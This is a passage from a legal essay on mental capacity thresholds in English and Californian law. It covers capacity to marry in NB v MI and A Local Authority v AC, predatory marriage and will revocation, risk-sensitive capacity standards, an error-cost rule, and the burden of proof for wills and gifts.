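In *NB v MI*, a woman tried to end her marriage by proving that she had lacked the capacity to marry. In 1995, when she was six, a car accident left her with a catastrophic brain injury. She later received a large sum in compensation, which a court-appointed deputy managed. She met her future husband at a family wedding, and they courted by telephone between England and Pakistan. On 1 June 2013 they married in Pakistan in front of about 500 guests. Two weeks later she flew home, and they never lived together again.

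Two experts thought the woman had lacked capacity to marry in 2013. Professor Barnes accepted that she had understood the nature of the marriage contract "at a very simple level", but said she could not think through where her husband would live or what part he might play in managing her compensation. Dr Prangnell added that she had not understood how an Islamic marriage in Pakistan differed from an English one. A third expert, Dr Kinch, interviewed her eight months after the wedding and found she had the capacity to marry. The woman told the court that in 2013 she had a "fairy-tale image" of marriage.

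Mostyn held that Barnes and Prangnell had set the standard too high. In his view, a person need only be able to understand, in broad terms, that marriage gives a couple the status of a recognised union and an expectation of each other's society, comfort and assistance. He preferred the word "expectation" because he thought few couples see their marriage in terms of enforceable rights and duties. Living together, love, sex and children are usual in a marriage, but he considered none of them essential to the contract. He found that the applicant had had capacity to marry and dismissed her claim.

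A low threshold normally protects a disabled person's freedom to marry. Here it stopped a woman from having her marriage annulled, although she could still ask for a divorce. Her husband took no part in the case, so nobody argued for the result Mostyn reached, and he had to test the experts' evidence largely by himself. The result is still persuasive, because many people marry without knowing where they will live in two years, and the experts' objections mostly concerned whether the marriage was wise.

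### A Local Authority v AC

AC, the young woman with a learning disability whose relatives faced forced marriage charges, met her proposed husband on 17 October 2024 at a family gathering in Pakistan. The marriage ceremony took place 16 days later. Her family said nobody had planned the marriage before the trip, and that the two were attracted to each other and wanted to marry quickly. Her mother said she had believed AC could make the decision. Somebody reported the marriage anonymously the day after the ceremony, and officers stopped the family at the airport when they returned to Britain.

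The capacity test was unusually important because of the criminal charges. The offence of forced marriage, under section 121 of the Anti-Social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014, normally involves violence, threats or some other coercion. But if the person lacks the capacity to consent, any conduct intended to bring the marriage about can be an offence. Booking the flights or hosting the ceremony might be enough. The section uses the Mental Capacity Act's definition of capacity, and there had been some discussion in the criminal case about whether English law had a definitive test of capacity to marry.

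On 24 July 2026 Hayden set out a new test in *A Local Authority v AC & Ors (Consent to Marriage)*. He thought Munby's questions about duties and responsibilities were much harder than they looked, and that an intelligent adult might hesitate for some time over them. Some couples negotiate a detailed prenuptial agreement, while others marry knowing nothing about the law. Munby's questions would require a person whose capacity is in doubt to analyse matters that many other brides and grooms never consider.

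The duties also vary. A wife may still have a duty of submission in some religious marriages, and couples in some arranged marriages see the choice of spouse as their parents' decision. Parliament had also introduced same-sex marriage and no-fault divorce since 2004. Hayden was particularly worried about women in cultures where marriage is their only way to have children and a family life, because too elaborate a test would deny them both.

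He therefore required each person to understand that they are making an agreement, rather than to understand its terms. Each must recognise that they are committing themselves to join their lives together, and must want other people to recognise that status. They must also understand that entering and leaving a marriage both take a formal process, and that the other person is making a promise in return. Both must have the capacity to engage in sexual relations, whether or not they intend to have any.

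| What the person needs | Munby, 2004 | Mostyn, 2021 | Hayden, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the usual duties of marriage | Yes | No, only of the couple's expectation of society, comfort and assistance | No, only of the agreement to join their lives |
| Understanding that spouses live together and love one another | Yes | No | No |
| Understanding that leaving a marriage takes a formal process | Not in his summary | Not in his summary | Yes |
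| Understanding of the financial effects | Not in his summary | No | Not in his summary |
| Capacity for sexual relations | Generally yes, as he said in 2006 | No | Yes |

The applicant in *NB v MI* would probably pass Hayden's test as well. She had known that marriage was a binding agreement for life, made by exchanging vows, and Barnes had accepted that she could consent to sexual relations. Hayden did not decide whether AC would pass it. AC's capacity was still in dispute in the criminal case, where her relatives maintained that she could decide for herself whether to marry and that the expert who had found otherwise was wrong.

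A month later, AC's solicitor, writing in Irwin Mitchell's *A Local Authority v AC* (2026), described the decision as a new legal test that clarified the law, and mentioned no appeal. However, Hayden and Mostyn are judges of the same rank, so neither can bind the other, and a later judge could still prefer *NB v MI* where the two decisions differ.

### The requirement about sexual relations

The disagreement over sex began with the case of MAB, an autistic man of 25 whose family hoped to arrange his marriage to his cousin in Pakistan. Everyone agreed that he could not consent to marry. Mental Health Law Online's *Re MAB; X City Council v MB (2006) EWHC 168 (Fam)* records that any assessment of capacity to marry also had to consider capacity to consent to sexual relations. Munby, again the judge, wrote that capacity to marry must, "generally speaking", include capacity to consent to sexual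 relations.

Mostyn focused on those two words. He accepted that somebody who can consent to marriage can usually consent to sex, because both thresholds are low, but he treated the two capacities as legally distinct. He gave three examples of people whose marriages are valid: a hypothetical man whose injuries had left him without the mental and physical capacity to choose sexual relations but who fully understood marriage, couples who live together as brother and sister, and people who marry late in life for companionship.

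Hayden thought the examples were irrelevant. The companionable couple have chosen not to have sex, and a person needs capacity to make that choice. The injured man has no choice to make, so in Hayden's view the question of his capacity does not arise. Hayden argued that a person who understands what marriage is, but does not understand sex or that it depends on both people's consent, would be very vulnerable as a husband or wife. He considered this situation "vanishingly unlikely" but refused to read the Mental Capacity Act in a way that would expose such a person to abuse.

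Hayden's reply to the example of the injured man is incomplete, because Mostyn had described someone who lacked mental as well as physical capacity. Under Hayden's test that man cannot marry, even if he and his fiancée want only company. Requiring capacity for sexual relations also brings back some of the complexity that Hayden had removed. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a person with that capacity must be able to understand that the other person has to be capable of consenting and must in fact consent. Depending on the circumstances, they may also have to understand the possibility of pregnancy and infection. This could easily be the hardest part of the test for AC.

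Marriage gives nobody a legal right to sex, so the law gives a wife who cannot consent the same protection as an unmarried woman. But Hayden was surely right that, in practice, she would find it harder to avoid sex. His rule protects people in that position, but it also prevents the few who want a marriage without sex, and cannot understand what they are declining, from marrying.

### Money and revoked wills

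None of this touches the widow's £300,000. Judges have disagreed about whether she must be able to understand what will happen to it.

In a 2016 case, the judge required a man to be aware that marriage may have financial consequences, but not to know how the divorce courts divide property. In *Re DMM* (2017), an elderly man with Alzheimer's disease wanted to marry his long-term partner, and a daughter objected. The Court of Protection judge held that he had to be able to understand that marriage would revoke his will, and found that he could. In *Mundell v Name 1* (2019), Mostyn J said the only financial knowledge needed was that a divorce might lead to a financial claim. He dropped that requirement in *NB v MI* (2021), reasoning that financial consequences were not part of the essence of marriage.

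His main objection was that the result of a financial claim is "a mystery" even to educated people and lawyers. That is a good reason not to require people to forecast a divorce settlement, but it has much less force against *Re DMM*. Understanding revocation requires no forecast. Someone could tell the widow in one sentence that if she marries, her will no longer counts and her husband may get most of what she leaves. Many capable people marry without knowing this, but they could understand it if told, and capacity depends on that ability.

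Requiring people to understand that marriage revokes a will would not lead to spouse vetting, because the will is revoked whoever the person marries. Section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act counts reasonably foreseeable consequences as relevant information, and the loss of an existing will is certain. *Re DMM* therefore seems the better decision on this narrow point. However, Hayden's summary of the new test does not mention money or wills, so an assessor who follows it need not ask about either.

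A person can avoid the problem by making a will in expectation of the marriage, but that requires testamentary capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mr Adrian Stuart Mundell v (Name 1)* reports that Mostyn suggested the man in that case sign a codicil, an addition to his will, before the wedding. Mostyn also thought it would be surprising if making a will required less capacity than marrying. Someone in Robert Park's condition, who can marry but cannot make a will, loses the old will and cannot replace it. The Court of Protection can make a will for a living person who lacks capacity, but somebody has to know about the marriage and apply in time.

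### Predatory marriage

In a predatory marriage, someone marries a vulnerable, often elderly, person to get their property. The low threshold makes this easier, and two Ontario cases show how much can depend on the threshold.

In *Banton v Banton* (1998), George Banton was 88 and living in a retirement home when he married Muna Yassin, a 31-year-old waitress in its restaurant. He then made wills in her favour. After his death, Mr Justice Cullity held those wills invalid because Banton had lacked testamentary capacity and Yassin had unduly influenced him. The judge thought she had planned to get his property. But he found that Banton had understood what marriage was and had been willing to marry, so the marriage was valid. Under Ontario law at the time, the marriage revoked an earlier will that had divided his estate among his five children. Banton therefore died intestate, and Yassin was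 entitled to a widow's share.

Undue influence invalidated Banton's wills but gave his children no second ground for challenging the marriage. In *Kicks v Leigh*, the court used the same doctrine to set aside an old woman's gift, even though she might well have had the capacity to make it.

In *Hunt v Worrod* (2017), by contrast, the court declared the marriage void. Kevin Hunt suffered a severe brain injury in an accident in June 2011. That October, a few days after he left hospital to live with his sons, a woman with whom he had had an on-and-off relationship took him away and married him. His sons went to court, and the judge accepted medical evidence that Hunt could not understand the responsibilities that marriage creates. Hunt was far more impaired than Banton, and he was still alive when his family acted, so doctors could examine him.

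English families face an extra obstacle, because a marriage without valid consent is only voidable in England, and nobody can have a voidable marriage annulled after one of the spouses has died. Until it is annulled, it counts as a marriage, and in *Re Roberts* (1978) the Court of Appeal held that it revokes an earlier will. If George Banton's case had arisen in England, his children could not have had the marriage annulled after his death, even if he had not known that he was getting married.

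### Raising the threshold

Judges could make predatory marriages harder by requiring people to understand more before they marry. At the extreme, they could require anyone who marries to have testamentary capacity as well, since the marriage may redirect their estate. That would follow the logic of *Re Beaney*, in which a gift of nearly everything required as much understanding as a will. But it would also prevent people like AC from marrying, even if they had no property to lose.

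A duty to understand revocation, as in *Re DMM*, would exclude fewer people. But neither change would help relatives who first learn of the wedding at the funeral, unless Parliament also made such marriages void. A higher threshold would not stop a frightened person from agreeing to marry if they understood what they were doing. Each item added to the test would also increase the number of people whose relatives could be prosecuted under section 121 for arranging a wedding, even without threats. The practical effect might be small, because figures prosecutors gave to Hayden show that they have brought only one to six forced marriage cases a year since 2015.

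### Checks before the wedding

Registration officials have a duty to stop a marriage if they think one of the couple lacks capacity, according to a government answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. Ann Craft Trust's *Forced Marriage for Marriage and Civil Partnership Registrars* says registrars need grounds to request a capacity assessment, but must also be ready to justify deciding against one. When a peer asked in March 2026 what protected people from forced or predatory marriage, a minister mentioned workshops that had helped registrars since 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Humanist Weddings Debate*, 2026).

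The government has proposed to do more in *Tying the knot* (2026), a Ministry of Justice consultation on weddings law in England and Wales that ran from 16 July to 24 September. Couples would send in their documents before attending interviews in person. The ministry's *Equality Impact Assessment* explains that registrars, having already read the papers, could spend the interview looking for signs of pressure or confusion. The ministry also asked whether registrars should have to use a set list of questions designed to detect forced, predatory and sham marriages. Couples would see information about consent and capacity when they gave notice online, and the notice itself would normally be published online too, which might give a worried daughter the chance to object.

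These checks would come at the right time, when a registrar can still talk to the couple separately and the marriage has not yet revoked any existing will. But people in the early stages of dementia may answer familiar questions well in a short interview. If the registrar applies Hayden's test, a woman may rightly pass it without knowing that the marriage will disinherit her children. Registrars also cannot single out older people for suspicion, because the Mental Capacity Act forbids assumptions based on age. In 2023 only 2.7% of women and 4.4% of men marrying someone of the opposite sex were 65 or over, so questions for every couple will mostly go to people at little risk.

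Other parts of the same reform could make supervision harder. Couples could marry almost anywhere, and in religious and humanist ceremonies they could consent through actions instead of words. Today's Family Lawyer quotes a solicitor, Gianna Lisiecki, who warns that vulnerable people could be exposed despite the safeguards. Most of the protection would have to come from the interview, since an officiant on a beach may know nothing about the couple. The Ministry of Justice plans to legislate only when parliamentary time allows.

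### Ending automatic revocation

The Law Commission recommended in 2025 that marriage should no longer revoke a will. Ontario had already made that change for marriages from the start of 2022. If the new rule had applied in 1994, George Banton's children would have inherited under his old will, and his marriage would still have been valid. The change removes much of the financial reward for a predatory marriage without making it harder for anyone to marry, and it preserves the earlier will even if the family discovers the wedding after the death.

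The objection to letting a will survive marriage is that it would weaken the position of honest spouses. Suppose a man makes a will at 30 leaving everything to his brother, marries at 40 and dies at 60 without thinking about the will again. Today his widow inherits under the intestacy rules. If the old will survived, she would get nothing under it and would have to bring a court claim against her brother-in-law, while grieving, for reasonable financial provision from the estate. The court might well award her a substantial sum, but the amount would be uncertain. Spouses who forget to update a will are probably much more common than predatory spouses.

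Most of those husbands, though, have years in which to protect their wives by making a new will. The victim of a predatory marriage often can't do this, because by the time of the wedding he no longer has the capacity to make a will. This favours the Law Commission's proposal, especially if couples are told when they give notice that their old wills will still stand. The proposal would not help a victim who had never made a will, since the new spouse would still inherit on intestacy. A predatory spouse could also spend the victim's money during the victim's lifetime, or ask the court for provision after the victim's death, although a judge could take the spouse's conduct into account.

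Mental Capacity Law and Policy raises the question of whether the reform would strengthen or weaken the case for a demanding capacity test. It should weaken the case, because once marriage no longer revokes a will, the widow does not need to understand that effect. The dispute between *Re DMM* and *NB v MI* then concerns only the claims a husband might make on divorce or after her death.

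## What makes a threshold higher or lower

English and Californian judges describe the capacity needed for a will in opposite terms. In *Re Beaney*, which the High Court of Justice quoted in *Kicks*, Martin Nourse wrote that the degree of understanding a will requires is "always high". In *Marriage of Greenway* (2013), the Californian appeal judge O'Leary called it "exceptionally low" and ranked marriage as the act that needs the least capacity, followed by wills and then contracts. Stefan O'Grady (2026) still cites that ranking. *"Sufficient" Capacity* (Radford and Frolik, 2006) reports that in many American jurisdictions a person who lacks the capacity to contract may still be able to make a valid will.

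If the English and California tests measured the same thing, a confused man might be able to sell his car but not make a will in Manchester, and the reverse could be true in Los Angeles. The choice of standard often decides a case. Evidence of mental decline that would not invalidate a will could defeat a transaction judged by the standard for contracts, according to *Capacity standards in California trust litigation* (Gilani, 2025).

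### Wills and contracts in England and California

The table compares what a person must be able to understand for each act.

| Act | England and Wales | California |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | On Hayden's test, an agreement to join two lives, with a formal way in and out (capacity for sexual relations is also necessary) | Enough to consent to being married |
| Ordinary contract | The general nature of the agreement | Rights and duties, probable consequences, risks, benefits and alternatives, as far as relevant |
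| Small gift | That the giver will not get the property back | The same list as for a contract, as far as relevant |
| Will | What a will does, the extent of the property and the claims of other people | What a will does, the property, and the testator's relations with family and others affected |
| Gift of almost everything | As much as for a will, including the claims of other people | The same list as for a contract, as far as relevant |

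The two tests for wills are almost identical, so "always high" and "exceptionally low" describe nearly the same requirement. The adjectives are also of little use in predicting results. O'Leary repeats an older Californian list of conditions that do not prove a testator incapable, including forgetfulness, mental confusion and failure to recognise old friends. English judges would mostly agree, since a testator with a poor memory can also have capacity under *Banks v Goodfellow*.

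Most of the disagreement is about contracts. England requires less capacity for a contract than for a will, while California often requires more. But even in California, the capacity needed for a contract depends on its complexity, according to *Capacity Standard to Execute Testamentary Instruments* (Corey, Ito and Stroh, 2012), a proposal from the State Bar's trusts and estates section. Buying a newspaper must therefore require less capacity than making a will.

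The two systems nearly agree on large gifts, since neither makes it easier to give away a house than to leave it in a will. O'Leary groups gifts with contracts, so a Californian who gives away her house must meet the higher standard for contracts. Nourse requires as much understanding for that gift as for a will.

California still sets a higher threshold than England for selling valuable property at a fair price. But raising the English threshold would change few results, because under *Hart v O'Connor* a buyer who had no reason to suspect the seller's incapacity keeps the property anyway.

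It is also doubtful that the acts can be ranked on a single scale. Lyle Greenway, a 76-year-old with dementia, wanted to end his marriage of 48 years. His wife argued that he lacked the capacity to decide this and that one of their sons was controlling him. The experts who had examined him disagreed. The appeal court upheld the finding that he had capacity, partly because he had granted powers of attorney six months before starting the case. It reasoned that granting them required more capacity than divorcing, so his ability to do so was good evidence that he could decide to divorce.

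In *Ginger v Mickleburgh*, by contrast, the English judge gave little weight to a power of attorney when deciding whether a father could make a will, because the tests are different. This approach seems safer when an illness affects a person's thinking about one subject in particular. A man may choose a sensible person to run his finances and still have delusions about his daughters. Greenway's powers of attorney were more useful evidence because they showed that he could plan ahead and that he wanted to keep his wife from controlling his affairs, which was also his reason for wanting to leave her.

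### Possible explanations

O'Leary found it "unclear" why the standards for marriage and wills are lower than for contracts, but suggested several reasons. None of the usual explanations fits every act.

The number and difficulty of the facts an act involves cannot fully explain how high its threshold is, partly because judges choose which facts count. They do explain why Robert Lintz's trusts, with their tax and property provisions, required more understanding than a will that divides a house between two children. But the gift in *Re Beaney* was about as simple as a property transaction can be, and it required as much understanding as a will. Marriage has many legal effects, yet its threshold is low because judges have decided that few of them matter. Mostyn left out the financial consequences, and Hayden left out the usual duties.

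The share of a person's wealth at stake explains why the threshold is higher for giving away a house than for giving away £200. It does not explain why gifts and marriage have different thresholds, since the widow may redirect her whole £300,000 by marrying. It also does not explain California's ranking, since a will normally disposes of everything the testator owns.

Reversibility better supports California's approach, because a will, unlike most gifts, can be revoked. But a woman with advancing dementia who makes a bad will in March may no longer be able to replace it in June, which would make it nearly as final as a gift.

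Marriage is also partly reversible, and the court in *O'Leary* made it easier to leave by holding that ending a marriage takes about as much capacity as entering one. It relied on *Higgason*, in which a 73-year-old woman with substantial assets had married a 48-year-old man with little or no money. About two weeks after the wedding, a court found her incompetent and appointed a conservator to manage her property. California's Supreme Court held that the divorce could still go ahead because she could form and express a wish to end the marriage. A low threshold for marrying is less dangerous when the threshold for divorce is also low, although in England a divorce does not restore a will that the marriage revoked.

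O'Leary also considered who suffers if the act turns out badly, and reasoned that a will does not harm its maker while she is alive. Financially, that is a good reason to require more capacity for a large gift than for a will, whereas Nourse required the same for both. But a testator can be wronged in another way if illness leads her to disinherit a child she loves.

O'Leary's next reason, the interests of people who have relied on a contract, seems to count against a higher threshold. A higher threshold lets more people escape their contracts, so innocent buyers and lenders lose more often. Their reliance is a good reason to check capacity carefully before anyone signs and to uphold the contract afterwards.

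The consequences of failure also vary. If a will is invalid, an earlier will or the intestacy rules decide who inherits, and the result may be tolerable. JD Supra's *Mental Capacity Standards in California* describes a common arrangement in which a trust holds most of the property and a will passes the rest to the trustee. The will may be valid under its lower standard even if the trust is not, though a gift to the trust is of little use unless an earlier version of the trust is still valid. If officials stop a wedding, nobody else can marry on the person's behalf. This helps explain the low threshold for marriage, but not why an English will should need more understanding than a contract, since a living seller can usually find another buyer but a dead testator cannot replace a failed will.

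The importance of being free to act explains the threshold for marriage best. O'Leary pointed to the fundamental right to marry. In California, people under a conservatorship may be able to marry even though they generally cannot make contracts. Corey and colleagues similarly opposed applying the contract standard to wills, because it would invalidate the plans of people who, despite age or illness, still know what they own and who should have it.

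But freedom can matter just as much in decisions for which the law demands more capacity. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) quotes the English medical case *Re T*: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Refusing life-saving treatment is at least as personal as marrying. The judge in *Re T* seems to have been concerned mainly with the harm that a mistaken refusal could cause, while Hayden worried more about the women whom a strict marriage test would exclude.

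### Two readings of the sliding scale

When a judge says that a more serious act requires more understanding, this can mean either that the person must understand more facts or that the person must be better able to understand the same facts. Nourse's phrase in *Re Beaney*, "degree or extent of understanding", allows both readings.

A widow gives £20,000 to her son and later gives her house to her daughter. If a higher threshold means understanding more facts, the second gift requires her to understand additional ones, such as the loss of her home and the effect on her other children. If it means having greater ability, she might also have to explain these points without prompting, or compare them more carefully than she would for a smaller gift.

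English law fits the first reading better. Section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act lists what a person must do with the relevant information. That list is the same for every decision, but the relevant information changes. *Re Beaney* itself measures a gift against the giver's other assets. Two men who give away everything they own, one £5,000 and the other £500,000, need to understand much the same things. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the richer man must understand them better.

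The first reading is also easier to apply. A solicitor can write down the facts, explain them in simple language and ask about each one. It is hard to know when the client has understood well enough on the second reading. The philosopher Malcolm Parker, whom Berens and Kim quote, complained that most accounts of a risk-related standard never describe what the different standards would look like.

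In practice the two readings overlap. A longer list puts more strain on memory and attention, so somebody who can follow two facts may be unable to weigh six together. And a test that seems to require deeper understanding often requires understanding another fact. For example, a woman who can repeat that the house will belong to her daughter may not grasp that her daughter could ask her to leave. It is more helpful for an assessor to say that she has missed this consequence than that she understands the transfer only superficially, because somebody can then try to explain it.

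### Capacity and risk

Most of the philosophical debate about the second reading concerns medical treatment. The bioethicist James Drane argued in 1984 that an assessor can err by stopping a competent person from deciding or by letting an incompetent person come to harm through a bad decision. The latter error becomes worse as the possible harm grows, so Drane wanted a higher standard of competence for decisions that could do more harm.

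Buchanan and Brock (1986) became the best-known defenders of a standard of capacity that rises with the danger of the choice. Their book *Deciding for Others*, which examined how to make decisions for elderly people who cannot make their own, argued that a varying standard gives "a better balance between the competing values of self-determination and well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* develops the argument. Doctors assess capacity, rather than follow any wish a patient can express, because society wants to protect people whose abilities are failing as well as respect free choice. Since assessment already serves to protect people, it seems reasonable to give protection more weight when a choice is more dangerous.

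*Difficult Capacity Cases* interviewed hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions about hard assessments, and several said they raise the threshold as the risk increases. One case concerned a woman with anorexia who also had difficulty swallowing. An assessor decided she lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. A speech and language therapist then found that some foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and the psychiatrist judged that she had capacity. As the study presents it, the main change was in the estimated risk.

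Mark Wicclair, the leading critic, objected that this makes competence depend on which option a person picks. Suppose the daughter asks her widowed mother to sign over the house. If the mother refuses, she keeps her home and risks little, so the threshold is low and she meets it. If she agrees, the threshold is high and she fails it. She is competent to keep the house but not to give it away, even though the same facts bear on both answers. Buchanan and Brock accepted this kind of result. Wicclair thought it showed that the theory was mistaken, because a person who is able to decide should be able to decide either way. Culver and Gert's *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990) also tied competence to a kind of decision, and held that a competent patient should be free to choose any option within it.

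The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether a failure would spoil her breakfast or lose her a place at chef school. A defender of the varying standard can agree and still say that the school may demand more than nine out of ten, just as the law may demand more of a person who is giving away a home. But the example shows that the higher demand comes from a wish to protect people, not from any change in what they can do.

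Brock later answered Wicclair by arguing that accepting and refusing are separate decisions, because the reasoning behind them differs. Other defenders treat the riskier answer only as a reason to investigate. A doctor need not test every patient who accepts good advice, but may assess one who refuses it. A patient who fails that assessment also lacked the capacity to accept. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* compares the problem to arithmetic, where a correct answer usually shows that somebody can do the sum and a wrong one raises a doubt. The comparison is less useful for gifts, because a judge has no correct answer against which to check a gift to a devoted daughter.

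In property law the odd result does little harm, because keeping a house does not require a legal act. If the mother lacks the capacity to decide about the gift, the house stays hers, as if she had refused. But if a patient lacks the capacity to refuse treatment, someone else may consent to it for her. The mother would face a similar problem only if keeping the house became dangerous, for example because she could not pay for care without selling it. It would then be unfair to accept her "yes" to a sale on little evidence of understanding and demand far more for a "no". Section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act avoids this by treating the consequences of both answers as part of the same relevant information.

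Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications on whether the threshold for capacity should vary with risk, and found that 22 supported a varying threshold. Twelve others supported a fixed threshold, with stronger evidence of capacity required when the risk is high, and seven supported neither view. Much of the dispute depended on how the writers defined competence. Of the 17 publications that defined it partly by factors outside the person, 16 supported a varying threshold, compared with none of the nine that defined it purely by the person's abilities.

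Wicclair's other main objection is that a varying standard can make respect for competent choices meaningless. A doctor who dislikes a choice can call it risky, raise the threshold and then find the patient incompetent. Legal thresholds are open to the same abuse. Reading the sliding scale as a list of facts also makes this abuse easier to correct, because a judge who adds a fact has to name it, and an appeal court can say that it was irrelevant.

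### The error-cost rule

The two errors Drane describes can also produce a rule about evidence, with the threshold itself fixed. Let *p* be the probability that a person had capacity for an act, L1 the loss from upholding the act if the person lacked capacity, and L2 the loss from striking it down if they had it.

Upholding the act is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L1. Striking it down is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × L2. Upholding is better if (1 − *p*) × L1 is less than *p* × L2, which is true whenever

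*p* > L1 / (L1 + L2).

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. If the losses are equal, the act should stand when capacity is more likely than not. The table uses invented figures for a marriage and for a gift of a house, and assumes in both cases that capacity is 60% likely on the evidence.

| | Marriage | Gift of a house |
|---|---|---|
| L1, loss from upholding an incapable act | 1 | 9 |
| L2, loss from striking down a capable act | 4 | 3 |
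| Probability of capacity needed | 1/5 = 0.2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Expected loss from upholding at 60% | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| Expected loss from striking down at 60% | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Better decision | Uphold | Strike down |

The rule combines the explanations that worked best. Irreversible harm to the person raises L1. L2 is raised by the value of being free to marry, the lack of any substitute if the act fails, and reliance by an innocent buyer. Under the rule, such reliance is therefore a reason to uphold a contract, as the Privy Council did in *Hart v O'Connor*.

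It also gives a milder answer to Wicclair. If the widow is 60% likely to have capacity, her refusal to give the house away can stand, because little harm follows if she lacked capacity, but a gift of the house cannot. People only need to be surer of her capacity before they let her take the larger risk, and they don't have to say that she has the capacity to refuse but lacks the capacity to give. This may be why none of the critics in Berens and Kim's review attacked the idea of asking for more evidence.

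Some writers doubt that asking for more evidence differs in practice from raising the threshold. In a borderline case it may not, since an assessor's unease could lead to the same finding either way. But the two approaches differ when the evidence is complete. If careful tests leave no doubt that a woman just meets a fixed threshold, the error-cost rule upholds both her small and large gifts, while a threshold that rises with risk could still invalidate the large ones.

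### Why courts do not apply the rule openly

Courts apply one civil standard of proof to all these acts. The Mental Capacity Act requires a decision on the balance of probabilities, and the trial judge in *Algo-Heyres* asked what was "more likely to be true than not true" (California Courts, 2023). In the rule's terms, this standard treats the two losses as equal. If judges used the figures in the table instead, a judge who was 70% sure that a bride had lacked capacity would still have to uphold the marriage, which would be hard to explain to her or her family.

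Judges would also have to value the losses, which have no common measure. In a dispute over the gift of a house, L1 includes the loss of an old woman's security and perhaps of her other children's inheritance, while L2 includes the defeat of her wish to reward the daughter who looked after her. One judge might put the ratio at three to one and another at one to one. Families and their lawyers could not predict the result, and the judge's opinion of the gift would affect it. A transfer to a greedy neighbour would seem a larger loss than a transfer to a kind daughter, so it would need stronger proof of capacity. This comes close to judging capacity by outcome, which the law officially rejects.

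The rule could even give different answers about the same document at different times. Corey and colleagues considered a proposal to judge a trust by the contract standard while its owner was alive and by the standard for wills after the owner's death. This makes some sense in terms of losses, because a bad trust can't hurt an owner who has died. They rejected the idea because the owner's death alone could make an invalid document valid.

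Courts therefore take account of these losses less directly. They can change which facts a person must understand, as Nourse did for gifts and Hayden did for marriage. Legislators can change who has to prove capacity. Under California's Civil Code, a person who is substantially unable to manage their money or resist fraud is presumed to be of unsound mind when they make a contract. O'Leary explains that the other side must then prove the person had capacity.

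The doctrine of undue influence also lets judges keep some thresholds low. Radford and Frolik place it in the "shadow land" between the capacity to make a will and the capacity to contract, where a person understands enough to make a will but cannot resist pressure from others. Corey and colleagues thought it a better defence against abuse than a stricter capacity test. If a court can use the doctrine to undo a gift that a daughter bullied her mother into making, a low capacity threshold does less harm, and capable people are freer to give.

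People who check capacity in advance can use the error-cost rule more freely than a judge. If a solicitor doubts a client's capacity to give away her house, he can ask her to come back next week, when she may be less tired and he can explain the gift again. If she is capable, this only delays her briefly. With L1 still at 9 and L2 reduced to 1, he should be 90% sure of her capacity before going ahead. L2 would be higher if she were dying, because a week's delay might mean she never made the gift.

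## Proof, independent advice and formalities

A judge who hears a dispute over a will or gift after the person's death has only the evidence that remains, so the result may depend on which side has to prove its case.

Capacity concerns only what a person was able to understand. Courts separately consider whether she actually understood and whether she chose freely, and a will or gift can fail on either ground even if she had capacity. Independent advice, doctors' reports, witnesses and public notice are precautions people can take before the act, while there is still time to correct a mistake.

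### The burden of proof

In English law, someone who relies on a will must prove that the testator had capacity, while someone who challenges a lifetime gift must prove that the giver lacked it.

The difference is smaller than it sounds, because in both cases enough doubt may require the other side to respond. Mr Justice Briggs set out the steps for wills in *Key v Key* (2010), and vLex's *Victoria Elizabeth Copley v Daniel Brent Winter* reproduces the passage. 39 Essex Chambers' *Pearce v Beverley* describes another judge starting from the same steps when a daughter challenged her father's will. In *Kicks*, the High Court of Justice drew similar steps for gifts from earlier cases.

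| | Will | Lifetime gift |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case | The person relying on the will | The person challenging the gift |
| What the court assumes at first | Capacity, if the will is properly signed and looks rational | Capacity, as for any adult |
| What the challenger must do | Raise a real doubt | Produce enough evidence for the court to infer incapacity |
| What happens then | The person relying on the will must establish capacity | The recipient must answer with evidence of capacity |

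The steps for gifts come mainly from *Gorjat v Gorjat*. Around the start of 2007 Jean Gorjat, a retired executive, told his Swiss bank to move his money into accounts held jointly with his second wife, Lucrecia. He died that May without a will. The money was then worth £1,823,160, and Lucrecia took all of it as the surviving joint owner. His three children from his first marriage argued that he had lacked the capacity to make the transfer.

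The deputy judge, Asplin (2010), first decided how much Jean had to be able to understand. The accounts were by far his largest asset, but he kept an equal right to them while he lived, so she set the standard a little below the one for a will. Lucrecia's lawyer objected to applying *Re Beaney* literally, because a man with £2 million who gave £1 million to one child and the rest to another a week later would need more capacity for the second gift. Asplin agreed that a court should not demand more for the second gift if the man had planned both from the outset. But she found no such plan here, partly because Jean had given away his house about three years earlier.

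Asplin thought it borderline whether the children had raised enough doubt to shift the burden of proof, but she found that Lucrecia had proved Jean's capacity anyway. The bank's manager said that Jean had moments of absence but was rational between them. Jean himself had raised the subject of providing for Lucrecia, and he knew that the transfer might disinherit his children. Asplin also accepted that the doubt must relate to the transaction in dispute, not just to the person's mind in general.

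Who has to prove capacity matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a widow signed a will and gave her son £20,000 on the same afternoon, and a judge cannot tell whether she had the capacity for either. The will fails because nobody has established her capacity, while the gift should stand because the challenger still has to prove the case overall. But Asplin said the recipient must prove capacity once the burden shifts, and on that wording the gift would fail too. The judge in *Kicks* thought it arguable that the burden never shifts under the Mental Capacity Act, which presumes capacity.

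### Knowledge and approval

A testator with full capacity may sign a will that does not say what he intended, perhaps because he never read it. A will is therefore valid only if the testator knew what it said and approved it, which lawyers call knowledge and approval. In *Singellos v Singellos*, everyone agreed that Mrs Singellos had testamentary capacity on 19 March 2008. Her son still challenged her will of that month, arguing that nobody had proved that she signed it properly or that she knew and approved its contents.

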